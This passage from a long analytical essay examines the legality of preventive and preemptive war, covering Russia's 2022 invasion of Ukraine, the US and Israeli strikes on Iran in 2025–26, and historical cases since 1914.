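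Putin spent far more of the speech on NATO than on Donbas. The alliance had expanded eastwards for years over Russian objections, and in December 2021 the United States and its allies had refused his demand to stop expanding it. He warned that a foreign military presence in the countries bordering Russia would "stay for decades to come or maybe forever".

Green, Henderson and Ruys (2022), three specialists in the law on the use of force, examined this claim within a month of the invasion. Their paper, *Russia's attack on Ukraine and the jus ad bellum*, found no evidence that NATO was about to attack Russia. NATO members kept few forces near their eastern frontiers, and several had resisted admitting Ukraine because they feared a direct clash with Russia. *Ukraine* (2022), by the London research institute Chatham House, also reported no threat of force against Russia from Ukraine or any NATO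 member. Russia later alleged that Ukraine hosted about thirty American-funded biological weapons laboratories, but the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN had no reason to believe this.

Using force against a threat that grows over decades is preventive war, and it fails even the last-window test. Green and colleagues compare Putin's reasoning to the American strategy of 2002 and find no legal basis for either.

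Putin also undercut his claim of necessity. In the same speech, he called Russia one of the most powerful nuclear states and promised defeat to anyone who attacked it directly. If he believed that, it is hard to see why Russia had to invade a neighbour to survive.

Putin's best argument was a comparison with 1941, when the Soviet Union put off obvious preparations for fear of provoking Germany, and the German attack cost it millions of lives in the first months. Governments do sometimes wait too long. But in February 2022 Russia was the country that had massed an army to invade, as Germany had done by June 1941 with about three million soldiers on the Soviet border.

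Putin also said that Ukraine wanted nuclear weapons. Ukraine had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil under the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia promised to respect its borders. Days before the invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky publicly questioned whether the agreement still held, but Ukraine had no known nuclear weapons programme.

### The later claim of preemption

On 9 May 2022, at the annual parade for the victory over Nazi Germany, Putin described the danger as much more imminent than he had before. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin delivers speech at Victory Day parade in Moscow* (2022), he said that Russia's enemies had been openly preparing an operation in Donbas and an invasion of Crimea. He said Russia had given "a preemptive rebuff to aggression", in the translation used by Michigan Public (2022). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *On Victory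 Day, Putin points fingers but doesn't escalate war* noted that he offered no evidence. Putin had plainly claimed preemption by May, although Allison dates his explicit use of the word to September, when Russia was moving to annex Ukrainian territory.

In March, the Russian Defence Ministry published documents as evidence that Ukraine had planned an offensive in Donbas for that month. It said Russian forces had found them during the invasion. Allison doubts the documents. Even if they were genuine, they could not explain why Russia attacked in February, because it did not find them until March. They would therefore fail the test that the Nuremberg judges applied to Germany's invasion of Norway.

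### Belgrade, Iraq, Libya and Syria

Putin listed Western wars that he considered illegal. He began with the 1999 bombing of Belgrade, which NATO had carried out without a UN Security Council resolution, but he did not name Kosovo. He complained that Western governments had distorted the Council's decisions on Libya, where it had authorised force in 2011 to protect civilians. He also cited Syria, where a Western coalition had fought without the consent of the Syrian government or the Council. He set Iraq apart from the other wars and recalled the American secretary of state holding up a vial at the UN while arguing that Iraq had weapons that did not exist.

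The article on E-International Relations argues that earlier Western wars supplied Russia's legal vocabulary, and that Russian and Western justifications are now "symmetrical". Some of Russia's claims do closely resemble Western ones. Its genocide claim resembles NATO's humanitarian argument of 1999, and its claim about a distant threat resembles the Bush doctrine. For Donetsk and Luhansk, however, Russia had a closer precedent in its own 2008 war with Georgia, when it accused Georgia of genocide and recognised two separatist regions there as states. The Soviet Union had also justified its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia without relying on American arguments.

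Putin's list of wars is flawed as a legal defence because he called those wars unlawful, and one state's unlawful war does not entitle another state to fight one. The list is much stronger as an accusation of hypocrisy. The governments that invaded Iraq on a contested reading of old Security Council resolutions had little credibility when they lectured others about the UN Charter, and many countries that had opposed the invasion still remembered it.

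But citing a precedent does not show that it caused the war. The order of events suggests that Russia would have invaded Ukraine even if the United States had not invaded Iraq. In Allison's account, Putin had prepared the attack well before tensions peaked in February, and his Foreign Ministry then had to put together claims to fit it.

The precedents Putin listed probably mattered more for how other countries responded. *Moving red lines*, an article on the uses of law in the war, treats legal arguments as a way for governments to communicate their causes, aims and limits to enemies and others. On this view, Putin was telling governments outside the West that they had no duty to take America's side. Some of them stayed neutral, though they may have had other reasons. India, for example, bought most of its weapons from Russia.

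### Fear or empire

Realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by power and fear, take what Putin said about NATO seriously. John Mearsheimer, the best known of them, has argued since 2014 that the West provoked Russia by drawing Ukraine towards the alliance, which had promised in 2008 that Ukraine would one day join. Ukraine was not close to joining in 2022, but its army was improving every year with Western training and weapons, and Ukraine could not credibly promise to stay neutral once it was strong. Because of this commitment problem, a Russian government that expected a short war had a motive to fight early, as the German government had in 1914.

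Critics of this view point to what Putin has written and said about Ukraine itself. In a July 2021 essay he called Russians and Ukrainians one people and claimed that modern Ukraine occupied Russia's historical lands. The essay became required reading for Russian soldiers. After the invasion he compared the war to Peter the Great's conquests. On 24 February 2022 he said Russia had no plan to occupy Ukrainian territory, but seven months later he annexed four Ukrainian regions, including areas his army did not hold.

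Finland joined NATO in 2023 because of the invasion and roughly doubled the alliance's land border with Russia, yet Russia did not attack it. If fear of NATO on the border had been the main cause of the war, one would expect a stronger reaction. This is only a rough test, since a realist can fairly reply that the Russian army was busy and that Ukraine matters more to Moscow than Finland does. Russia also made Ukrainian neutrality a central demand when the two sides negotiated in March 2022, so its concern about NATO was real. But Ukraine matters more to Moscow in large part because of the history that Putin set out in his essay.

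The two explanations are easier to combine than their supporters suggest. In 2022 Russia was losing its chance to bring Ukraine back under its control, rather than its last chance to avoid being attacked. That is still a motive for preventive war in Fearon's model. Allison reaches a similar view from the speeches. He thinks Russia's legal claims were expedient, not sincere, and sees more conviction in Putin's language about history.

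### The Council, the Assembly and the Court

On 25 February 2022 the Security Council voted on a draft resolution, co-sponsored by 82 states, that condemned the invasion. The Lieber Institute's *Russia's "Special Military Operation" and the (Claimed) Right of Self-Defense* records 11 votes in favour and 1 against, with China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstaining. Russia cast the vote against, which vetoed the draft. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania (2022) protested that Russia, as a party to the dispute, should have abstained under Article 27. It is at best arguable that this duty covers a vote on a demand to stop an invasion, and the Council counted Russia's vote.

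Two days later the Council voted, again by 11 to 1, to call an emergency session of the General Assembly, the first it had called in four decades. Russia could not block this because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore Russia's aggression and demand that it withdraw. Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea and Syria voted with Russia. China and India abstained, which fell well short of endorsing Russia's claim of self-defence.

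On 16 March 2022, in its first order in Ukraine's case, the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations immediately. The vote was thirteen to two, with the Russian and Chinese judges dissenting. Russia ignored the order. The Court had seen no evidence for Russia's allegation of genocide, and it doubted that the Genocide Convention allowed one state to use force inside another to prevent genocide. Allison writes that the Court rejected Russia's genocide claims, but this is a slight overstatement, because the order was interim and left the final decision for later.

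In February 2024 the Court narrowed the case, holding that a state that goes to war over a false accusation of genocide may break other rules of international law but does not thereby break the Genocide Convention. The Convention was the only basis for the Court's jurisdiction, so it could not rule on whether the invasion was legal. It kept only Ukraine's request for a declaration that there is no credible evidence of Ukrainian genocide in Donbas. In December 2025 the Court also admitted counter-claims in which Russia accuses Ukraine of breaking the Convention, although Russia had told the Court in 2022 that its war had nothing to do with the Convention. The Court has not yet decided either side's claim.

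Ukraine and the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, agreed in June 2025 to set up a special tribunal for the crime of aggression. The tribunal could directly examine Russia's plea of self-defence if it ever tries a senior Russian leader.

### The votes since 2025 and the state of the war

The largest change at the UN was in the position of the United States. On 24 February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, the Assembly passed a resolution drafted by Ukraine and its European allies that again named Russia as the aggressor. Only 93 states voted for it, while 65 abstained and 18 voted against, including the United States and Russia. The same day, the Security Council adopted an American text that called for a swift end to the war without assigning blame. Ten members voted for it, including Russia, and the other five, all European, abstained.

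A year later the Assembly backed Ukraine again with 107 votes, and the United States abstained. The resolutions differ in wording, so their vote totals are only loosely comparable. Many governments that began abstaining wanted negotiations or did not want to quarrel with Trump, so the falling totals are poor evidence that they now accepted Russia's legal case.

The war has killed hundreds of thousands of people. Russia's advances slowed through 2026, and Russia controls about 20 per cent of Ukraine, according to a Reuters figure in Soha's *Nga*, a Vietnamese news analysis. In November, Ukrainian negotiator Davyd Arakhamia said after talks in Abu Dhabi that the two sides could reach a deal before the end of the year, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026). Putin then told American envoys in Moscow that he would not reduce his territorial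 demands or accept foreign peacekeepers, according to Daily Sabah's *Putin holds firm on Ukraine demands, offers brief cease-fire* (2026).

Hyatt (2026) reports in *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports* that by early December the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, doubted that Russia was serious about the talks but said they would continue. Russia has meanwhile widened the talks to cover European security as a whole. European governments see this as a return to Russia's demand that NATO pull back from eastern Europe, which they had refused before the invasion.

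## The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make bombs to use against Israel. He added that Israel had to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it later would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The raid was preventive, since Iraq was years away from having a nuclear weapon.

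Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a "clear violation of the Charter". It recognised Iraq's right to redress but imposed no sanctions on Israel. The United States voted in favour. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, quotes the American reasoning in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*. American officials saw no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and they held that a state's capacity to injure or even destroy another "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force".

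Forty-four years later Israel bombed Iran's nuclear plants, and the United States joined in.

### June 2025 to December 2026

In 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from a 2015 agreement that had tightly limited Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran gradually stopped observing the limits. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. No other state without nuclear weapons was producing such material. On 12 June the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its obligations to the agency.

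Israel began bombing that night, while Iran and the United States were still negotiating. Its aircraft hit nuclear sites and military bases, but also factories and apartment buildings, and killed at least 263 civilians in the first week, according to Just Security's *Indefensible*. On 22 June American aircraft bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, Iran's three main nuclear sites. Fordow lies deep under a mountain, and only the United States had bombs that might reach it. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. Iran responded with a token attack on an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped on 24 June.

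In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters, and Trump threatened to intervene. The United States and Iran still resumed talks, with Oman as mediator. Oman's foreign minister announced in late February that a breakthrough was near. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect points out that the United States and Israel attacked a few hours later, on 28 February. Their first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989.

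Iran fired missiles and drones across the region, including at Gulf states that had taken no part in the attack, and Iranian-backed armed groups in Lebanon, Yemen and Iraq joined the war. Iran set out to block the Strait of Hormuz, which carries a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas in peacetime. The United States then blockaded Iran's ports. A ceasefire began on 8 April, according to Devdiscourse's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), and an interim deal followed. The United States said it had lifted the blockade when the deal took effect on 18 June, according to The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026).

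The deal broke down almost at once. On 20 June Iran's Revolutionary Guard declared the strait closed again. Iran's military command blamed American and Israeli violations of the ceasefire, according to The Straits Times' *Iran closes Strait of Hormuz over ceasefire violations* (2026). On 15 July the United States reimposed the blockade because of Iranian attacks on shipping, according to Arab News' *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran’s attacks on ships* (2026).

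By early December the blockade had turned back or diverted 163 ships, according to the American military command quoted in CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The British navy's monitoring centre counted at least 17 attacks on ships in November. Iran says the strait will stay closed until the United States meets seven conditions, and Trump says he no longer needs a deal. He said on 4 December that new Israeli strikes on Iran would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government.

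Both sides now claim to be acting in self-defence. On 23 November Iran's foreign ministry called the blockade an act of military aggression and invoked Article 51, according to The Korea Times' *Iran says will use 'all available means' to counter US blockade* (2026). The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists the blockade of another state's ports, so whether Iran is right depends mainly on whether the war itself was lawful. Even a valid claim of self-defence against the United States would not entitle Iran to attack the tankers of countries that are not fighting it.

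### Israel and the threat to its existence

In a letter to the Security Council on 17 June 2025, Israel called Iran an "existential and imminent threat". Of these two terms, only "imminent" has a recognised place in the law, because a threat to a state's survival does not by itself give the state a right to use force.

Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law in Britain, tested the claim against the main readings of self-defence. According to Middle East Eye, he found that most international lawyers consider a right to strike at distant threats "legally untenable". The strict reading of Article 51 plainly ruled the attack out. Even under the last-window test, Israel would have had to show that Iran intended to attack it, not just that Iran was getting closer to a bomb. He concluded that the 2025 attack was "almost certainly illegal", and Middle East Eye reports that he found the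 same flaw in the case for the 2026 strikes.

The available intelligence supports his view of Iran's intent. In March 2025 the American director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not authorised one. Intelligence agencies can be wrong, as they were about Iraq, but Iran would have had to decide to build a bomb before deciding to use one against Israel.

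The best case for Israel comes from two Israeli law professors, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, who do not think the 2026 attack was lawful. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, they write that they know of no other modern state that has called for another's destruction so openly and for so long, and put so many resources behind it. Iran armed groups around Israel's borders, built ballistic missiles and enriched uranium. The Security Council could have acted against this but did not. Under the law, Israel therefore had to wait to use force until a possibly fatal attack was imminent. Shany and Cohen also doubt that the threat of retaliation would reliably deter leaders with Iran's religious ideology. They suggest that governments in this position may fall back on an older "right to self-preservation", which would override the ordinary rules. They would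 find this troubling but understandable.

Their critics respond in Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* that states can contain a hostile neighbour in many ways short of war, including sanctions, and that the United States abandoned one of them when it left the 2015 agreement. They also doubt that Israel or the United States would accept a right of self-preservation if other states used it against them. This second objection seems decisive. After June 2025, Iran's leaders could say with some justice that two nuclear powers threatened their state's existence, so a rule that allowed Israel to strike in February 2026 would also have allowed Iran to strike first in January.

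The success of the June 2025 strikes made the 2026 attack harder to defend. When Shany and Cohen assessed the 2025 campaign, they gave weight to how close Iran was to a bomb, and by all accounts the strikes set the programme back. Michael Schmitt, who had done much to promote the last-window test, was open to the idea that Israel had met it in June 2025. According to Shany and Cohen, he and two colleagues wrote shortly before the 2026 attack that there was no longer a similar justification.

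### The claim that a war was already under way

The defenders' main answer is that nobody needed to show an imminent attack in 2026, because Iran was already at war with Israel and the United States. Charles Dunlap, a retired American general and military lawyer who teaches at Duke University, makes this argument at length in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), published on his blog, Lawfire.

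Dunlap begins with Iran's record. The Pentagon blames Iranian-backed militias for the deaths of 603 American troops in Iraq. Iran fired missiles at American bases there in January 2020, after the United States killed one of its generals. Militias it supports attacked American forces more than 170 times between October 2023 and early 2024. Under a doctrine called "accumulation of events", a series of small attacks can together amount to the armed attack that Article 51 requires. Dunlap adds that the United States has never accepted the International Court's distinction between an armed attack and a lesser use of force. On the American view, Iran's arming and training of the militias could be enough to trigger the right of self-defence.

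Brian Egan, a State Department legal adviser under President Obama, said that a state that has lawfully begun to defend itself does not have to show that another attack is imminent before each further strike. Dunlap cites a war crimes tribunal's ruling that the law of armed conflict continues to apply until a "general conclusion of peace", and there has been none between Iran and the United States. Ken Watkin, formerly the senior lawyer of the Canadian armed forces, likewise saw the 2026 attack as the continuation of an existing conflict.

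Shany and Cohen accepted a version of this for Israel in 2025. They thought Iran was so deeply involved in the attacks by Hamas, Hezbollah and others after October 2023 that Israel was still defending itself against an armed attack. Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American professor of international law, disagreed. She said in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* that an armed conflict requires organised fighting between the two sides, and that there was none on 13 June.

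Finucane's reply to the 2026 version first distinguishes two bodies of law. One governs how armies must behave during a war, and the other determines whether a state may use force at all. Capturing a single soldier can be enough to create an "armed conflict" under the first, because lawyers want prisoners and civilians protected as early as possible. If the existence of such a conflict also settled whether a state may use force, Russia could have justified its 2022 invasion of Ukraine by pointing out that the two countries had been in an armed conflict since 2014.

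Finucane also thinks the Americans misused Egan, who was talking about armed groups and required that the first use of force be lawful and that hostilities not have ended. In Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, Finucane recalls that Trump announced the "Official END" of the war in June 2025, and that the State Department listed it in October among eight wars he had ended. American officials could not name an Iranian attack on the United States or Israel between that ceasefire and 28 February 2026. Finucane doesn't think Iran's two missile barrages against Israel in 2024 count as the missing attack either, because both followed Israeli strikes on Iranian officials or Iran's allies.

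Finucane is right about the distinction. North and South Korea have had an armistice since 1953 but no peace treaty, so on Dunlap's reasoning either could resume the war at any time without a new justification. The Security Council rejected a similar argument in 1951, when Egypt claimed a belligerent's right to stop ships bound for Israel. It said that after two and a half years of armistice, neither side could reasonably claim to be an active belligerent. The precedent is not exact, because the 2025 ceasefire was shorter and much less formal. But eight months without major fighting between the two sides is long enough to expect an explanation of why force became necessary again.

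### Rubio's expected retaliation

On 2 March 2026 Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, gave a different reason. He said the United States knew that Israel was likely to attack Iran, and that Iran would then immediately hit American forces. He told reporters, "We were not going to sit there and absorb a blow before we responded."

*Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*, by the Israeli law professor Eliav Lieblich in Just Security, takes this argument more seriously than most critics did. A state that attacks preemptively ordinarily has to predict what one enemy will do. Under Rubio's theory, the United States had to predict both that Israel would attack and that Iran would respond by attacking Americans. If there were an 80 per cent chance that Israel would attack, and an 80 per cent chance that Iran would then attack Americans, the chance of both would be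 only 64 per cent. Lieblich thinks this extra uncertainty is probably reason enough to reject such claims under the law.

He still asks whether the argument could ever work. Suppose state A is about to attack state B, and B has threatened to respond by attacking state C, which has no part in their dispute. If A's attack is lawful, C might in theory be allowed to disarm B beforehand, but if it is unlawful, it is less clear whom C should act against, since A would be responsible for provoking B's response.

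None of this helps the United States, because it had planned the attack with Israel for months, and Trump boasted of supplying the intelligence that located Khamenei. Lieblich argues that a state that is helping to carry out an attack cannot plead self-defence against the response. It must first stop helping and use whatever influence it has to prevent the attack. The United States seems to have had considerable influence over Israel. In December the Associated Press reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had come close to ordering new strikes on Iran but held off when he failed to get American support. His office called the report false.

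Trump contradicted Rubio within hours by saying that Iran had been going to attack first, and Rubio later retreated from the claim.

### The letter of 10 March

The United States reported its action to the Security Council ten days after the attack. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026), Ambassador Mike Waltz described the war as the latest stage of an ongoing armed conflict and said the United States was defending both itself and Israel. He accused Iran of expanding its missile production to shield the rebuilding of its nuclear programme. He wrote that any assessment of how imminent the threat was must take account of "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct", starting with the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. He also said the United States had exhausted peaceful measures.

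Waltz did not name a specific armed attack by Iran on Israel that had led the United States to come to Israel's defence. Finucane made the same complaint about the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025), which justified the earlier strikes partly by the United States' "vital" interest in eliminating Iran's nuclear programme. A state's interests, however vital, are not a ground for self-defence under the Charter.

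The appeal to decades of misconduct cannot establish imminence, because past attacks can help to show that an enemy is willing to attack again but not when it will. Finucane argues that any right of self-defence arising from the embassy seizure expired at the latest when Iran freed the hostages under a 1981 agreement. He notes that the United States did not rely on such a right even when its navy fought Iran's in 1987 and 1988. Statements by officials in Trump's own government were also evidence against an imminent attack. Rubio had said shortly before the war that Iran was not enriching uranium at the time. The director of the National Counterterrorism Center resigned on 17 March and wrote that Iran had "posed no imminent threat to our nation".

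Dunlap makes a better case for imminence than Waltz did. Dunlap had concluded thirteen years earlier that Iran did not pose an imminent threat, but he thinks the facts and the law have changed since. In his view, most authorities now judge imminence by the circumstances as a whole, including the scale of the possible harm and whether the defender will have another chance to act. A nuclear attack would be catastrophic, and Iran might not need a long-range missile to carry one out, because it could hide a bomb on a ship bound for New York. Iran had also lost more than 70 air defence systems and radars in 2025 and was trying to buy replacements from China. Rubio said on Capitol Hill on 2 March that within about a year to eighteen months Iran would reach what he called the "line of immunity", when it would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could do anything about it.

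This is a coherent reason for fighting in February 2026 rather than a year later, but it is almost exactly the reasoning behind preventive war. Rubio was describing a power shift in which Iran would soon be harder to attack, just as the German general staff expected Russia to be after 1917. The last-window test also requires that the enemy has resolved to attack, and neither Rubio nor Dunlap offered good evidence that Iran had. Few states have explicitly accepted that test in any case, so it is hard to agree with Dunlap that the law has changed that much.

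The case for necessity is also weak. Dunlap relies on the long record of failed diplomacy and sees no reason to think Iran would have given up its nuclear ambitions. Finucane answers that diplomacy had constrained the programme until Trump withdrew from the 2015 agreement, and that Oman's mediators expected technical talks the following week. The timing of the attack reportedly depended on an opportunity to kill Khamenei. The talks might well have failed, as many had before, but the fact that they were still under way weakens the claim that no alternatives to force remained.

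Dunlap's third justification is the killing of protesters in January, which he thinks may have created one of the rare cases for humanitarian intervention. He cites an Iranian activist's figure of 20,000 to 30,000 deaths over two nights, though he accepts that the exact number is unknown. UN members endorsed a "responsibility to protect" in 2005, but he concedes that states never turned it into a right to intervene without the Security Council's authorization. He also concedes that most commentators consider NATO's Kosovo campaign unlawful. The United States and Israel neither justified their campaign as a rescue nor limited it to one. An early estimate was that it killed more than 1,200 civilians. They included most of the roughly 170 people who died when American missiles hit a school.

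The American case changed again on 21 April, when the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He relied on the ongoing conflict and on the defence of Israel. According to Finucane, he no longer argued that Iran had been about to attack. Shany and Cohen observe that Trump's report to Congress of 2 March (White House 2026) had not mentioned an imminent attack either. The president, the secretary of state and the legal adviser each described a different emergency. Government lawyers often plead several grounds at once, which is not improper, but a government that goes to war because of an emergency usually knows from the first day what the emergency is.

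### How other states reacted

The United States voted to condemn Israel in 1981, but in 2026 it was fighting alongside Israel and could veto any condemnation. The Security Council met on the day of the attack. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, few members criticised the United States and Israel as firmly as they criticised Iran's retaliation. PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026) reported that France called the escalation dangerous for everyone but sharply criticised Iran for not cooperating with inspectors. Britain denied taking part and condemned Iran's attacks on neighbouring countries.

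After six Gulf states complained about Iranian missile and drone attacks, the UN Security Council responded on 11 March 2026 by adopting *Resolution 2817 (2026)*. It passed no equivalent resolution about the attack that had started the war.

PBS reported that Canada and Australia openly supported the American and Israeli operation, Russia, China and Spain criticised it, and many governments condemned only Iran's response. Shany and Cohen add Ukraine and Albania to the supporters. Italy and Spain rejected the operation's legality, while France questioned it but blamed Iran for the wider escalation. The African Union condemned both sides. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said the American and Israeli strikes had violated the Charter.

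Some European governments that usually stress international law gave it less weight in this case. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said that classifying the events legally would have "relatively little effect" and that this was no time to lecture allies. Belgium's foreign minister said the operation did not comply with the rules but had to be weighed against reality. Its defence minister called the strikes "absolutely justified" and left the legal question to lawyers. The Dutch foreign minister said international law was not the only framework that applied.

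Shany and Cohen think such governments may have treated the attack as "illegal but legitimate", a phrase from the Kosovo debate. They link this tolerance to the massacre of protesters and to Iran's attacks on its neighbours. Their critics suspect that the governments feared Trump or hoped for a good result. Both explanations are probably true of some governments, but neither provides much support for a new legal rule, because these leaders avoided calling the attack lawful. Some of the condemnations are also weak evidence of legal principle. For example, Russia's president denounced the attack as a violation of international law four years after invading Ukraine.

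The critics of Shany and Cohen also point out that the United States and Israel never asked the Security Council to authorise the war. They could not blame a veto, since they would not have had the necessary nine votes even without one. Nor did they go to the General Assembly, as Ukraine's supporters had done in 2022. In 2003 the United States and Britain had at least tried to win the Council's support before invading Iraq.

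### Whether such strikes work

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined cases from the Second World War onwards in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that this was more likely when the two states had already fought each other, when their foreign policies diverged, and when the state with the programme was highly autocratic. Israel and Iran meet all three conditions. This pattern makes it harder to tell what strikes achieve, because the states that are attacked are often also the ones with the strongest reasons to want a bomb.

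In a second study, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann found that some attacks had slowed the programmes they hit, but thought the conditions for success would rarely recur. The clearest success is probably Israel's destruction of a secret Syrian reactor in 2007. Syria had only one such reactor, depended on North Korean help to build it, and did not try again before civil war broke out in 2011.

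Saddam Hussein started a secret nuclear weapons programme after the raid on Osirak. For many years people also counted the raid as a success, since Iraq never built a bomb. The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used documents and accounts from the programme's scientists in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that Iraq had no organised effort to build nuclear weapons before the raid, although some of its leaders wanted the option. Afterwards Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist, from detention to run the secret programme. Without the reactor, Iraq had to learn to enrich uranium, which was slower and more difficult. Despite much waste and confusion, it was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. It then lost the 1991 Gulf War, and UN inspectors found and dismantled facilities that the American-led coalition had not bombed because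 it had not known about them.

Nobody can know what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor. He might have started a weapons programme anyway, and during the war with Iran he had reason to. But Braut-Hegghammer's evidence makes it hard to claim that the raid ended the danger, because it replaced a reactor that foreign inspectors could visit with a programme hidden from them.

Iran's nuclear program was much further along in 2025 than Iraq's had been in 1981. Iran already knew how to enrich uranium and had a large stock of it, so bombing could destroy buildings and machines but not the knowledge. Fakti.bg's *IAEA warns about Iran* reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. This delayed the program, and supporters of the strikes can fairly say that Iran still has no bomb. But in February 2026, eight months after the strikes, the United States and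 Israel considered the remaining danger serious enough for a much larger war.

Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium remains unverified. The IAEA last estimated it at 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent as of 13 June 2025, the first day of the Israeli bombing, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). By the agency's standard, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in March 2026 that he believed much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, but his inspectors have not been able to check. In June he still expected them to return under the interim deal (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*), but the deal collapsed.

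The IAEA has also never seen an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, reports that diplomats suspect it is in the Isfahan tunnels. In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material. Inspectors have recently visited only one Iranian site, the Bushehr power station. Iran says monitoring of the bombed sites cannot resume while the United States threatens to attack them again, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*.

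The IAEA's board referred the matter to the Security Council in September. According to the United Nations, two permanent members cast vetoes on 17 September under "Non-proliferation", the Council's agenda item for Iran's nuclear programme.

The danger of a mistaken attack, which Monteiro's model describes, has grown now that the inspectors are shut out. Before June 2025, inspectors could measure Iran's stockpile to within a fraction of a kilogram. Israel and the United States must now rely on satellite pictures of vehicles near a tunnel entrance and reports from their spies to decide whether to strike again.

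## Whether the prohibition on force still restrains great powers

Article 2(4) had been in force for eighty years when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and the Security Council could do nothing to stop them. Lawyers have argued for most of that time about whether the rule restrains the strongest states at all. The main cases since 1914, including the strikes that governments considered and dropped, compare as follows:

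| Case | What was feared | How near it was | Legal claim | Who objected | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany goes to war, 1914 | Russia's growing army | About three years | A French march into Belgium; necessity | Britain, which declared war | Defeat and the fall of the monarchy |
| Germany invades Norway, 1940 | Allied bases in Norway | Allied plan ready, but German planners expected no early landing | British breaches of neutrality; later, self-defence | The Nuremberg judges | Convictions at Nuremberg |
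| US considers war on the Soviet Union, 1945–55 | Soviet atomic weapons | Years | None | Many officials, most voters | No attack |
| US blockades Cuba, 1962 | Soviet missiles | Missiles in Cuba, no sign of a launch | Vote of the Organization of American States | Soviet Union | Promise not to invade; missiles leave Turkey |
| US considers bombing China, 1964 | A Chinese bomb | Weeks to a test, years to an arsenal | None | State Department planners | No attack |
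| Soviet Union threatens China, 1969 | China's growing arsenal | Years | No formal claim | US, mildly | No attack; China turns to the US |
| Israel bombs Osirak, 1981 | An Iraqi bomb | Years | Self-defence | The whole Security Council | Condemnation; a secret Iraqi programme |
| US and Britain invade Iraq, 2003 | Hidden weapons reaching terrorists | No stockpiles; a nuclear weapon at least five years off | Revived Council resolution of 1990 | France, Russia, China and others | Almost 4,700 troops killed |
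| Russia invades Ukraine, 2022 | NATO and a stronger Ukraine | Years | Self-defence; aid to two "republics"; genocide | 141 states | Sanctions, huge losses, Finland in NATO |
| Israel and the US attack Iran, 2025–26 | An Iranian bomb | No known decision to build one | Self-defence; later, an ongoing conflict | Russia, China, Spain and others | Attacks on US forces; Hormuz closed; inspectors shut out |

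None of the attackers had good evidence that an enemy was about to strike, though Germany came closest in 1940. Yet every attacker after 1945 claimed self-defence or an earlier Security Council authorisation. None told the UN that it was fighting a preventive war, even when its leaders had described a distant danger in speeches at home.

Most of the harm to the attacking states came from the wars themselves. Only Russia suffered heavy penalties from countries it had not attacked. As far as the documents show, law also played a small part in the decisions not to strike, compared with doubts about whether a strike would work and what the enemy would do next.

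Some cases don't fit the general patterns. Governments usually treat their allies leniently, but the United States voted to condemn Israel in 1981. Every country in the comparison that was bombed or invaded after 1945 lacked nuclear weapons, which suggests that fear of retaliation matters more than law, but China had none in 1964 and the United States did not attack it. The comparison also has a bias that adding more cases would not fix. It includes only occasions when someone in government wanted to strike, because governments that never consider an attack leave no record of the decision.

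### Franck and Henkin

In *Who Killed Article 2(4)?* (1970), Thomas Franck, a law professor in New York, reviewed 25 years in which Britain, France, India, North Korea, the Soviet Union and the United States had all used force unlawfully. He concluded that states, above all the superpowers, had usually put national interest ahead of treaty obligations.

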